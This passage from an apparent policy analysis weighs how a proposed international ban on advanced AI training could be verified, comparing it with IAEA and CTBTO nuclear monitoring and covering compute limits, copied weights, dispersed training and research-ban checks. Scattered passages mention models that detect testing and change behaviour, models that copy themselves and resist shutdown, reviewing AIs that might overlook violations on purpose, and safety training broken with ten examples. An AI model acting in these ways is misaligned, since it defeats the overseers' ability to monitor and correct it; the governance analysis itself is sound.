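All of these methods need people in the building to install probes, guard cables and look into alarms. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-running declared work. Based on reasoning rather than a trial, they think that inspectors with continuous access to the chips, together with cameras, sensors and re-runs, could prevent violations at a monitored site.

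Inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating, but they can easily confirm that it is switched off. The MIRI draft would require chips to stay off if monitors could not verify their use, and inspectors would keep checking that they were off.

| Method | Largest test so far | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Decades of use in nuclear plants | Ready, but can't identify the computing |
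| Chips' built-in readings | Up to eight chips in one machine | Prototype; needs tamper-proof readings |
| Inspectors' own current probe | One chip | Prototype |
| Limits on traffic between machines | Four chips in two machines | Prototype; the software version is nearly ready but relies on the operator |
| Exact re-running of inference | Several chip types and models | Prototype |
| Exact re-running of training | 48 chips for a month | Works, at about five times the normal cost |
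| Rhythm in a whole site's power use | Computer simulation | Idea |
| Fingerprints of all data in and out | Partial software simulation | Design |
| Signed statements from the chips themselves | Single chips | Needs research for large runs |
| Secure facility that both sides trust | None | Idea |

Baker and colleagues say the methods that depend on chips, taps and sensors need substantial progress before states can rely on them. If a ban took effect before then, governments would have to choose between trusting operators who say their computing is permitted and switching off many of the chips that provide today's AI services.

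## Where does software's small physical footprint break the comparison?

Better sensors could make AI chips easier to inspect, but a ban would forbid the software made with those chips, and software lacks several properties of plutonium that inspectors rely on. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro contrasted AI with arms control. They wrote that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs are general-purpose, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

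### The dangerous amount keeps shrinking

The IAEA has counted 8 kilograms of plutonium as one bomb's worth since 1977. Critics such as Cochran want a much smaller figure, but that would be a one-time correction, because a chain reaction dies out if there is too little plutonium. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computation that an AI model of a given ability requires, and so far the requirement has kept falling.

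Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that developers in 2019 could match a well-known image classifier from 2012 with 44 times less computation, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. Language models seem to have improved faster. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The paper, which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, comes from MIRI, as does the draft ban.

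In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that better methods improve leading models each year as much as a sixfold increase in computation would. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they looked at three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra computation did not explain. To get that gain from computation alone, a developer would have had to multiply computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

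The uncertainty is large. The three Llama families separately gave 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

A cluster of 780 H100s running at half speed would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The table shows how much computation a model of the same ability would need in later years if methods kept improving at a steady rate.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed, at threefold a year | H100s for a one-month run | FLOP needed, at sixfold a year | H100s for a one-month run |
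|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 780 | 10^24 | 780 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 260 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 87 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 29 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1 |

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches 10^22 FLOP, below which the draft provides for no oversight, after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, it gets there in about 2.6 years. A month-long run would fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster an owner could leave unregistered, after 3.5 years at the slower rate or 2.2 at the faster one. The equivalent for plutonium would be a drop in the significant quantity from 8 kilograms to 80 grams within 4.2 or 2.6 years.

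Models trained with 10^24 FLOP are already public, so the drop in compute needed to train them matters less than the drop for the strongest models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model within the draft's limit after about 2.6 years, and without any oversight after about five. If it falls threefold a year, this would take about 4.2 and 8.4 years.

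backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation, and adds that the figure includes post-training. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by contrast, examined thousands of public models and mapped the best performance that developers could reliably reach with a given amount of computation. That limit stayed stable over time for most tasks but changed for mathematical reasoning. This may explain part of the disagreement with Ho and colleagues, who say that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If so, a sixfold annual fall may be typical of some abilities and far too fast for others. This offers the drafters little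 reassurance, because they worry most about AI that can do AI research, which depends heavily on reasoning.

The pace may also be rising. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes. Faster gains in ability may not bring faster gains in efficiency. But if efficiency gains also doubled their pace, sixfold a year would become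 36-fold, and a hundredfold drop would take about 15 months.

This difference between software and plutonium does the most damage to a lasting ban. Scher and colleagues want their ban to hold for decades if necessary, but its limits on computation would stop working within a few years if research continued at the recent pace.

### A finished model is a file

If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, inspectors have at least some chance of noticing the shortfall. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no equivalent of "material unaccounted for."

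The copy is also easy to move. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models of 2026 at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer would take a little over two hours. A stored file gives off no radiation, heat or sound that an inspector could use to identify it.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold a one-terabyte model, which is within the draft's allowance of 16. Compressed versions need fewer. The draft lets people run existing models freely because its drafters don't regard them as catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model got out, the same allowance would let anyone with a small cluster run it.

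A government that regretted making such a model could not easily prove it had destroyed every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even an honest developer ends up with many copies, because a large model is trained as copies on different chips and saved repeatedly. A dishonest developer could extract the weights from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare the remaining material with records of what its plants had produced. If an AI developer wiped every drive in front of inspectors, they still could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

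Published weights are the extreme case, because thousands of people may have downloaded them before any government reacts. A ban would therefore start from whatever models were already public, and these are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Each month of delay before a ban would add stronger public models that the ban could not recall.

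The draft's cap on post-training would prevent large improvements to these models but not small changes, which can matter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. No chip register could detect a computation that small. The paper recommends that governments build controls into chips instead of restricting downloads, arguing that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. But built-in controls would come too late for the millions of chips already sold.

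How much copying matters depends on when a ban begins. If no one has yet trained a dangerous model, a ban on large training runs could work even with every existing model still in circulation. Once a dangerous model leaked, it could be copied for everyone, whereas stolen plutonium is enough for only a limited number of bombs. Governments would then have to watch how people used even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

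Barnett also considers models that could copy themselves to new machines and resist shutdown. A report from the research organisation RAND explores extreme responses to such a model, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and shutting down global internet infrastructure. Barnett notes that even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

### Training in many places at once

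The methods for finding a hidden data centre work best on large sites. If a developer could train a model at many small sites linked over the internet, there might be no large site to find. MIRI reported in 2026 that training spread across hardware too small to trigger monitoring could exceed every existing or proposed limit on computation. It proposes countering this with chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

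Barnett also suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and, if that proved insufficient, reducing their maximum size. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although competent violators might disguise them. The limits on traffic between machines that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested would not help, because they work only at sites that monitors already know about.

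Specialists disagree about how far this will go. Ansari says it is unclear whether models trained with little communication between sites can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they can, Ansari thinks the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade. Mueller, the strongest sceptic Ansari discusses, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all networked computers, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

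Watching only the leading companies would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Dispersal is nonetheless a smaller problem for a ban than the fall in the computation that AI development needs. Spreading chips out mostly defeats satellites and electricity meters, which already struggle to find 780 chips in one place. Sales records remain useful because somebody still had to make, sell and deliver the chips, and a project at a hundred sites has more possible informers than a project at one. A state could split up uranium enrichment too, but it would have to move uranium between plants, and each plant would collect telltale particles, unlike a server room.

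As methods improve, though, a violator needs fewer chips and therefore fewer sites and accomplices. The two problems together are worse than either alone.

### No instrument measures danger

Inspectors can detect a nuclear explosion and weigh plutonium, but no physical measurement shows whether an AI could overpower humanity, which is what the draft ban is meant to prevent. Its drafters use the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, as a substitute, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

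FLOP is a rough proxy for a model's abilities. Two teams that use the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities, largely because of what they do after pre-training, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. When Anthropic supported a Californian AI safety law, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that a rule at that level alone may miss capable models, and since June 2026 the company has argued for 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

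In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. Laboratories would agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as a limit. It does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are imperfect because the companies measure loss on different texts and ran the ability tests under different settings.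 Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks.

Testers could instead examine the finished model, as Anthropic proposes, including its ability to evade monitoring and how much it contributes to developing new AI. But by then the model already exists as a file. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that longer tasks need more computation during the test. If testers cap the computation, the model runs out on the hardest tasks first and looks weaker than it is.

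Inspection is also harder for AI because recent models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, whereas plutonium behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Full access to the weights and training records does not solve this, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a report by METR staff on public models' ability to do AI research, found that measurement may be getting harder as models improve.

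The IAEA avoids a similar problem because its inspectors don't have to prove what missing material was for. The draft ban does the same by making any run above 10^24 FLOP a violation, whatever the resulting model can do. Monitors then only have to estimate FLOP, and the people who set the limit make the harder judgement. Their limit will sometimes forbid a harmless model or permit a dangerous one, and governments will argue over every change to it. These errors and disputes make an agreement harder to reach and maintain, but they hinder enforcement less than shrinking computation or copied weights do.

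### What the replies depend on

Frontier training still needs very large sites. Again assuming the chips run at half their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about 78,000 H100s busy for a month, and a run of 10^25 about 7,800. The larger run is well within the range where satellites and electricity records are useful. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that monitors may be able to rely on size for less time than treaty drafters assumed, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a leading model in secret today.

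This reply holds as long as developers get most of a model's ability from one big training run. But they can already get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Barnett argues that if dangerous abilities required a lot of this extra computing, they might be possible only on large clusters that monitors were already watching. A new method that needed far less computation would be a bigger problem for enforcement, since it could make any training limit obsolete.

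Restricting research would slow the shrinkage. If restrictions cut progress to 1.7-fold a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, a hundredfold drop would take about eight and a half years instead of 2.6. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. They would be harder to check than a chip register, but fairly few people can advance the frontier, and a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed.

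That argument assumes that people do the research. If AI models could do it instead, a violator would need only a copy of the right model and enough chips to run it, and monitors would have to track a file instead of famous scientists. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this change has begun. Barnett wants governments to act before models can automate AI research, not just before models become dangerous in themselves, because once such models exist, monitors would have to watch how people run models as well as how they train them.

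Barnett's remaining reply is that governments could keep the option of a ban open without imposing one now. They could:

- find out where existing chips are, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work
- steer small buyers towards renting computing power in the cloud, which keeps the chips in a few large data centres
- stop the equipment for making advanced chips from spreading to states unlikely to accept verification
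- pay for better chip-use verification
- require developers to report their models' abilities, and exchange such information between the United States and China.

Barnett groups the ways of losing the option by how hard they would be to undo. Failed chip monitoring is reversible. Losing track of chips and the spread of methods for dispersed training are difficult to reverse. Better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

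Barnett concedes that none of these developments has a clear point of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. This is a reason to start early, but it also means that nobody can tell a hesitant government how much time it has, or show that it isn't already too late. The early steps don't depend on any particular training method, but they would be worth most if AI continued to need many specialised chips. They would achieve little if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model, which is Barnett's example of when limits on computation would probably stop being feasible.

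## How much of the work was done by narrow instruments, and how much by human judgement?

Limits on computation become less effective as AI methods improve, so monitors of an AI ban would increasingly have to judge code, research plans and people's statements as well as count chips. Nuclear monitoring also relies on human judgement. Analysts correct most of what the CTBTO's software produces, and IAEA staff compare many kinds of evidence to reach conclusions about a country.

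### How analysts correct the CTBTO's automatic lists

Software at the CTBTO's data centre groups the stations' signals into events and issues its final automatic list after about six hours. Analysts then go through the list event by event. They reject false events, correct the others and search the recordings for anything the software missed. The CTBTO aims to release the reviewed list within ten days, and within two once the treaty is in force. The first three rows of this table give the totals from June 1999 to May 2023, taken from *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues.

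| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final automatic list | Software | 1.27 million events |
| Late Event Bulletin, the full reviewed list | Analysts | 945,000 events |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin, limited to events that enough stations recorded | Analysts, using fixed criteria | 760,000 events |
| Screened bulletin | Software | About 68 percent of the Reviewed Event Bulletin |
| Verdict on whether an event was a nuclear test | Member states | Each government's own view |

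The software makes many mistakes. In *Exploiting the skills of waveform data analysts* (2010), CTBTO staff members Pearce and Spiliopoulos reported that over ten years analysts had discarded almost 30 percent of the events on the final automatic list and substantially changed another 50 percent. Analysts had also added about a fifth of the events on the full reviewed list. So for every 100 automatic events, they left about 20 with little or no change and added 17 or 18 new ones.

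Later estimates of the share of events added by analysts vary with the counting method. Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, found that analysts added 167,966 events between 2010 and 2022, or about 36 a day. These made up 27 percent of the full reviewed list, or 36 percent under a second way of matching the lists. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, estimated that analysts find 17 to 21 percent of events by searching the recordings.

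The totals since 1999 suggest that analysts reject more than 30 percent of automatic events. If they added 20 to 27 percent of the 945,000 reviewed events, they kept only about 690,000 to 756,000 of the 1.27 million automatic events and dropped the other 40 to 46 percent.

The first automatic list, which goes out after an hour, is even less reliable. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 587,407 events from the automatic list with the analysts' list and found that analysts had rejected more than 58 percent of them.

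One cause is that the software builds an event from the stations that recorded something and ignores those that didn't. Suppose stations in Australia, Alaska and Kazakhstan each pick up an unrelated tremor, and the arrival times happen to fit a single earthquake in the Pacific. If a sensitive station much closer to the supposed earthquake recorded nothing, an analyst would notice and reject the event. Analysts also know which stations usually detect tremors from a given region, what those tremors look like at each station, and what a faulty station's data look like.

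Wang and colleagues describe a magnitude 4.4 event off Chile that eight seismic stations detected. The software identified the type of wave correctly at only one of them. It included the event in its first list but dropped it from the next two, and analysts had to restore it. By the formula for hard rock, an unmuffled bomb of about 860 tonnes would produce the same magnitude. The network's 500-tonne threshold therefore depends on analysts as well as seismometers.

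Better software has reduced the analysts' work but has not replaced them. Since January 2018, they have used a program called NET-VISA, which uses past data to estimate the probability that a set of signals comes from a real event. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues report in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that it adds about seven events a day to the full reviewed list, an increase of 4.6 percent. Cohen and colleagues trained a simple model to copy the analysts' reasoning, including what they infer from stations that detected nothing. Set to keep 95 percent of the real events, it rejected 59 percent of the false ones. A more complex model rejected 72 percent, but its decisions are harder to explain, which matters when a government may dispute them.

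Limited analyst time affects what the CTBTO publishes. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20 percent of the workload exceeds the team's capacity, so the CTBTO often brings in two outside helpers. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) write in *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* that the criteria for the Reviewed Event Bulletin date from a pre-treaty trial and were meant to limit the load on analysts and computers. The share of analysts' events that the bulletin leaves out rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 26 percent in 2022.

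Human review is also less exact than the instruments. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) notes that the only formal standard for signals analysts add is their own experience and their task of not missing events of concern.

### Who decides whether an event was a nuclear test

After the analysts finish, software screens out events that look natural or harmless. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagrán, Mialle and Graham) found that the software removes about 32 percent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. It doesn't test another 35 percent, because they are below magnitude 3.5, and it has too little data on 19 percent. The remaining 14 percent are tested but not screened out, which is about 14 events a day when the bulletin lists 34,000 to 39,000 a year.

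The software also compares P-waves with S-waves at nearby stations, but the CTBTO doesn't use the result for screening. People decided they would rather leave some earthquakes on the list than risk removing a real explosion by mistake.

The treaty's protocol (reprinted in CTBTO 2023) requires both automatic processing and "interactive human analysis". Member states make the final judgement. They can use any other data they have and ask the CTBTO's experts for help free of charge. The United States makes its own assessment at the Air Force Technical Applications Center and, according to the National Research Council, doesn't rely on the CTBTO's screening. Few governments seem to want the screened version of the bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues count 15 subscriptions to it and 117 to the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

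The CTBTO still expects inspectors on the ground to provide final confirmation of a test, and it scheduled a six-week practice inspection in Namibia for October and November 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025).

### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a country

Roughly once a year, IAEA analysts evaluate each state's nuclear programme as a whole, comparing the state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside information. Krawec credits the system's success to this comparison of overlapping sources. A state that wants to hide a plant has to keep all the sources consistent, and one contradiction is enough to start an inquiry.

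Software sorts the public material before analysts check it. The IAEA's Open Source Information System, the database that Krawec would copy for AI, searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology, and an AI model ranks how relevant each item is likely to be. Each analyst covers certain countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the items about them.

The model that ranks articles for analysts doesn't need to understand a nuclear programme. If it ranks a dull article too highly, an analyst loses a minute reading it. An analyst may never read an important article that it ranks too low, but a sample or a shipping record might still reveal the same activity.

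Most IAEA inspectors have a background in science or engineering, which suits measuring material and comparing a plant with its design, but few could design a bomb. When the agency had to assess weapon designs, as in Iraq after 1991 and in Libya in 2004, it brought in specialists from nuclear-armed states. Those states already had the knowledge, and the NPT forbids them to help others acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA could therefore recognise a weapons programme without employing people who could build a bomb, though it depended on governments with their own interests in the outcome.

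### Why narrow tools were enough

Monitors use seismometers, particle analysis and seals to answer one narrow question each, and the nuclear treaties reduce most violations to questions of that kind, such as whether an explosion took place. Bomb designers knew far more about bombs than the inspectors did, but they could not stop an explosion from shaking the ground or enrichment from leaving particles.

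People handled the cases that the instruments left unclear. They could do so because there were few such cases compared with the raw data, and because people had time to study them. An analyst can spend days on a suspicious tremor, since the recordings will not change.

A cap on computation would work similarly. The rule would be a numerical limit, and large training runs need many chips and a lot of power. An instrument such as a current probe would raise an alarm, and inspectors would then investigate. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets, and neither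 these nor a current probe would have to interpret the model.

A ban on research lacks both advantages. The evidence consists of ideas, code and conversations, which look much the same whether the work is forbidden or not. An engineer who rewrites part of a training program may be fixing a fault or testing a better algorithm.

The experiments can also be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding by Barnett that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at half speed could do that much computation in about three days, and both the cluster and the computation would be too small for any oversight under the MIRI draft. Researchers often need larger experiments to test whether an idea works at full scale, and those would be easier to detect.

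### Ways to check a research ban

In the same paper, Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of known chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. These are some of the main ones:

| Mechanism | What monitors could learn | Is advanced AI needed? |
|---|---|---|
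| Whistleblower channels, with rewards and asylum | That a secret project exists | No |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Whether someone has done forbidden work | No |
| International search warrants | What notes, code and experiment records contain | No |
| Auditors stationed in AI companies | What declared staff are working on | No |
| Signed statements from several employees | Whether staff will vouch for their employer at legal risk | No |
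| Review of training code on monitored chips | Whether a run uses a new method | Helpful, but people could review a small number of runs |
| Automated code review | Whether a company's code contains forbidden research | Yes, with people checking what it flags |
| Automated checks on what people ask AI models to do | Whether someone is using a model for forbidden research | Yes, at least a good classifier |

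Most of the mechanisms that need no advanced AI have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff and to visit any site at short notice, though no state has requested such a visit. The mechanisms also include lie detectors, but the scientific evidence doesn't show that they are reliable for screening, so Scher suggests using them only to prompt further investigation.

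*Article IX* of the treaty text accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on people in a similar way. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people to watch might be manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands are relevant to frontier development. The annotations to *Article IX* cite a much smaller figure from David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

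A legal ban would also discourage most researchers from continuing. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A government could use the same powers to suppress dissent or legitimate science, and Scher warns that many of the mechanisms would need strong safeguards.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, and automated review to be the best way to monitor declared organisations. An AI would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and pass only suspicious cases to people. This resembles the arrangement in Vienna, except that the software would have to judge what a piece of research is for.

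### Would the reviewer have to be as capable as the researchers?

One argument that enforcing a ban on AI development would require expert judgement is that research can be disguised. A researcher can rewrite an experiment to look like routine maintenance, whereas a nuclear tester cannot change the rate at which xenon decays. A reviewer who understands the field less well than the researcher may not notice. If AI models do the research, they could also produce far more code than people could read, so the reviewer would have to be an AI. Scher's conditions for automated review support part of this argument. The reviewing AI would have to be good at the relevant skills, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the checks itself.

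The rule could still be easier to apply than the research is to do. With the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques, a reviewer would only have to check whether a method is on the list, without predicting what it might lead to. The reviewer would hold up anything unfamiliar until the developer explained it. This would block some harmless work, and a disguised method might pass as an approved one. But the reviewer would have advantages the developer lacks, since it would see the code and logs and could demand a re-run.

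Governments also wouldn't need to build a stronger AI for the job, because the draft leaves existing models in use and companies already use such models to review code for faults. If a ban stopped progress, reviewers could use models about as capable as any that a declared company was allowed to run. The harder problem is trusting the models, because nobody can yet be sure that a model won't overlook a violation on purpose or fall for a trick. People could check a random sample of the code the AI had passed.

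The nuclear record gives some support to the view that inspectors need access and good instruments more than they need to match the expertise of the people they inspect. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme mainly because they had no right to enter the buildings, and smarter inspectors would not have had that right either. Once inspectors did get access, ordinary scientists with good instruments could expose work by specialists who knew much more about weapons.

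But nuclear monitoring has never been used to enforce a rule against ideas. The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions but does not stop governments from designing bombs on computers. US law does treat information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, but no foreign inspector checks compliance. Nuclear inspectors have also never faced a violator whose work consisted entirely of writing, or an opponent that could work out and counter their methods faster than they could change them.

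Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Even a brilliant reviewer would have no code from them to review, so monitors would again depend on informants and intelligence. Once AI models can do the research, inspectors might find almost nobody to interview.

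## What happened once a violation was detected, and would an AI ban leave time to act?

Seismometers, dust samples and auditors can reveal that a state has broken a rule, but it is up to governments to make it stop. In the nuclear field, governments have been worse at stopping violations than inspectors have been at detecting them. North Korea tested its first bomb fourteen years after IAEA samples contradicted its plutonium declaration.

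### From the IAEA Board to the Security Council

When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and can refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild, such as withdrawing technical help. Only the Security Council can authorise force or order sanctions that every country must apply, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto either.

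The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, after the country refused the special inspection. The Council merely asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT. The United States then negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with IAEA inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea later tested five more bombs. Scher and colleagues, whose draft AI ban relies on similar penalties, concede that the penalties on North Korea were not enough.

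The Council did more about Iran, which the Board reported in 2006 for failing to cooperate with the investigation into its undeclared work. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it didn't. A 2015 deal between Iran and six powers suspended the sanctions in return for closer inspection and a 3.67 percent limit on enrichment, far below the roughly 90 percent used in bombs.

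The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then broke the limits one after another, cut the inspectors' access in 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent. UN sanctions returned in 2025, after talks to restore the deal failed. Verification had worked, but it could not preserve the deal after one government stopped supporting it.

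### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly over undeclared nuclear material and work. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, so the visit never took place. The attacks continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency stopped inspecting as soon as the bombing began, and that by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

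The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency counts as one bomb's worth. Nobody outside Iran has accounted for the uranium since. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, so the check was overdue by the end of July 2025.

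In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By mid-November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant and four facilities in Tehran, all undamaged. They had not entered any of the seven bombed plants that held nuclear material, and Iran had not sent the report it owed on what was left there.

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate an end to the war. The deadline passed on 17 August, and Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) described the talks' fate as unclear after new clashes. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that some nuclear sites were hit in the second war, while The Jerusalem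 Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. Twenty-three members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia have vetoes (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council met on 27 October, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to let inspectors in. Many observers saw the referral as largely symbolic (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

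Iran's foreign ministry blames the whole dispute on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the first finding, which the Board made a day before the bombing, but they are a better explanation for the loss of access that followed.

In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, and proposed that inspectors return in small steps. The agency still didn't know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was targeted in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

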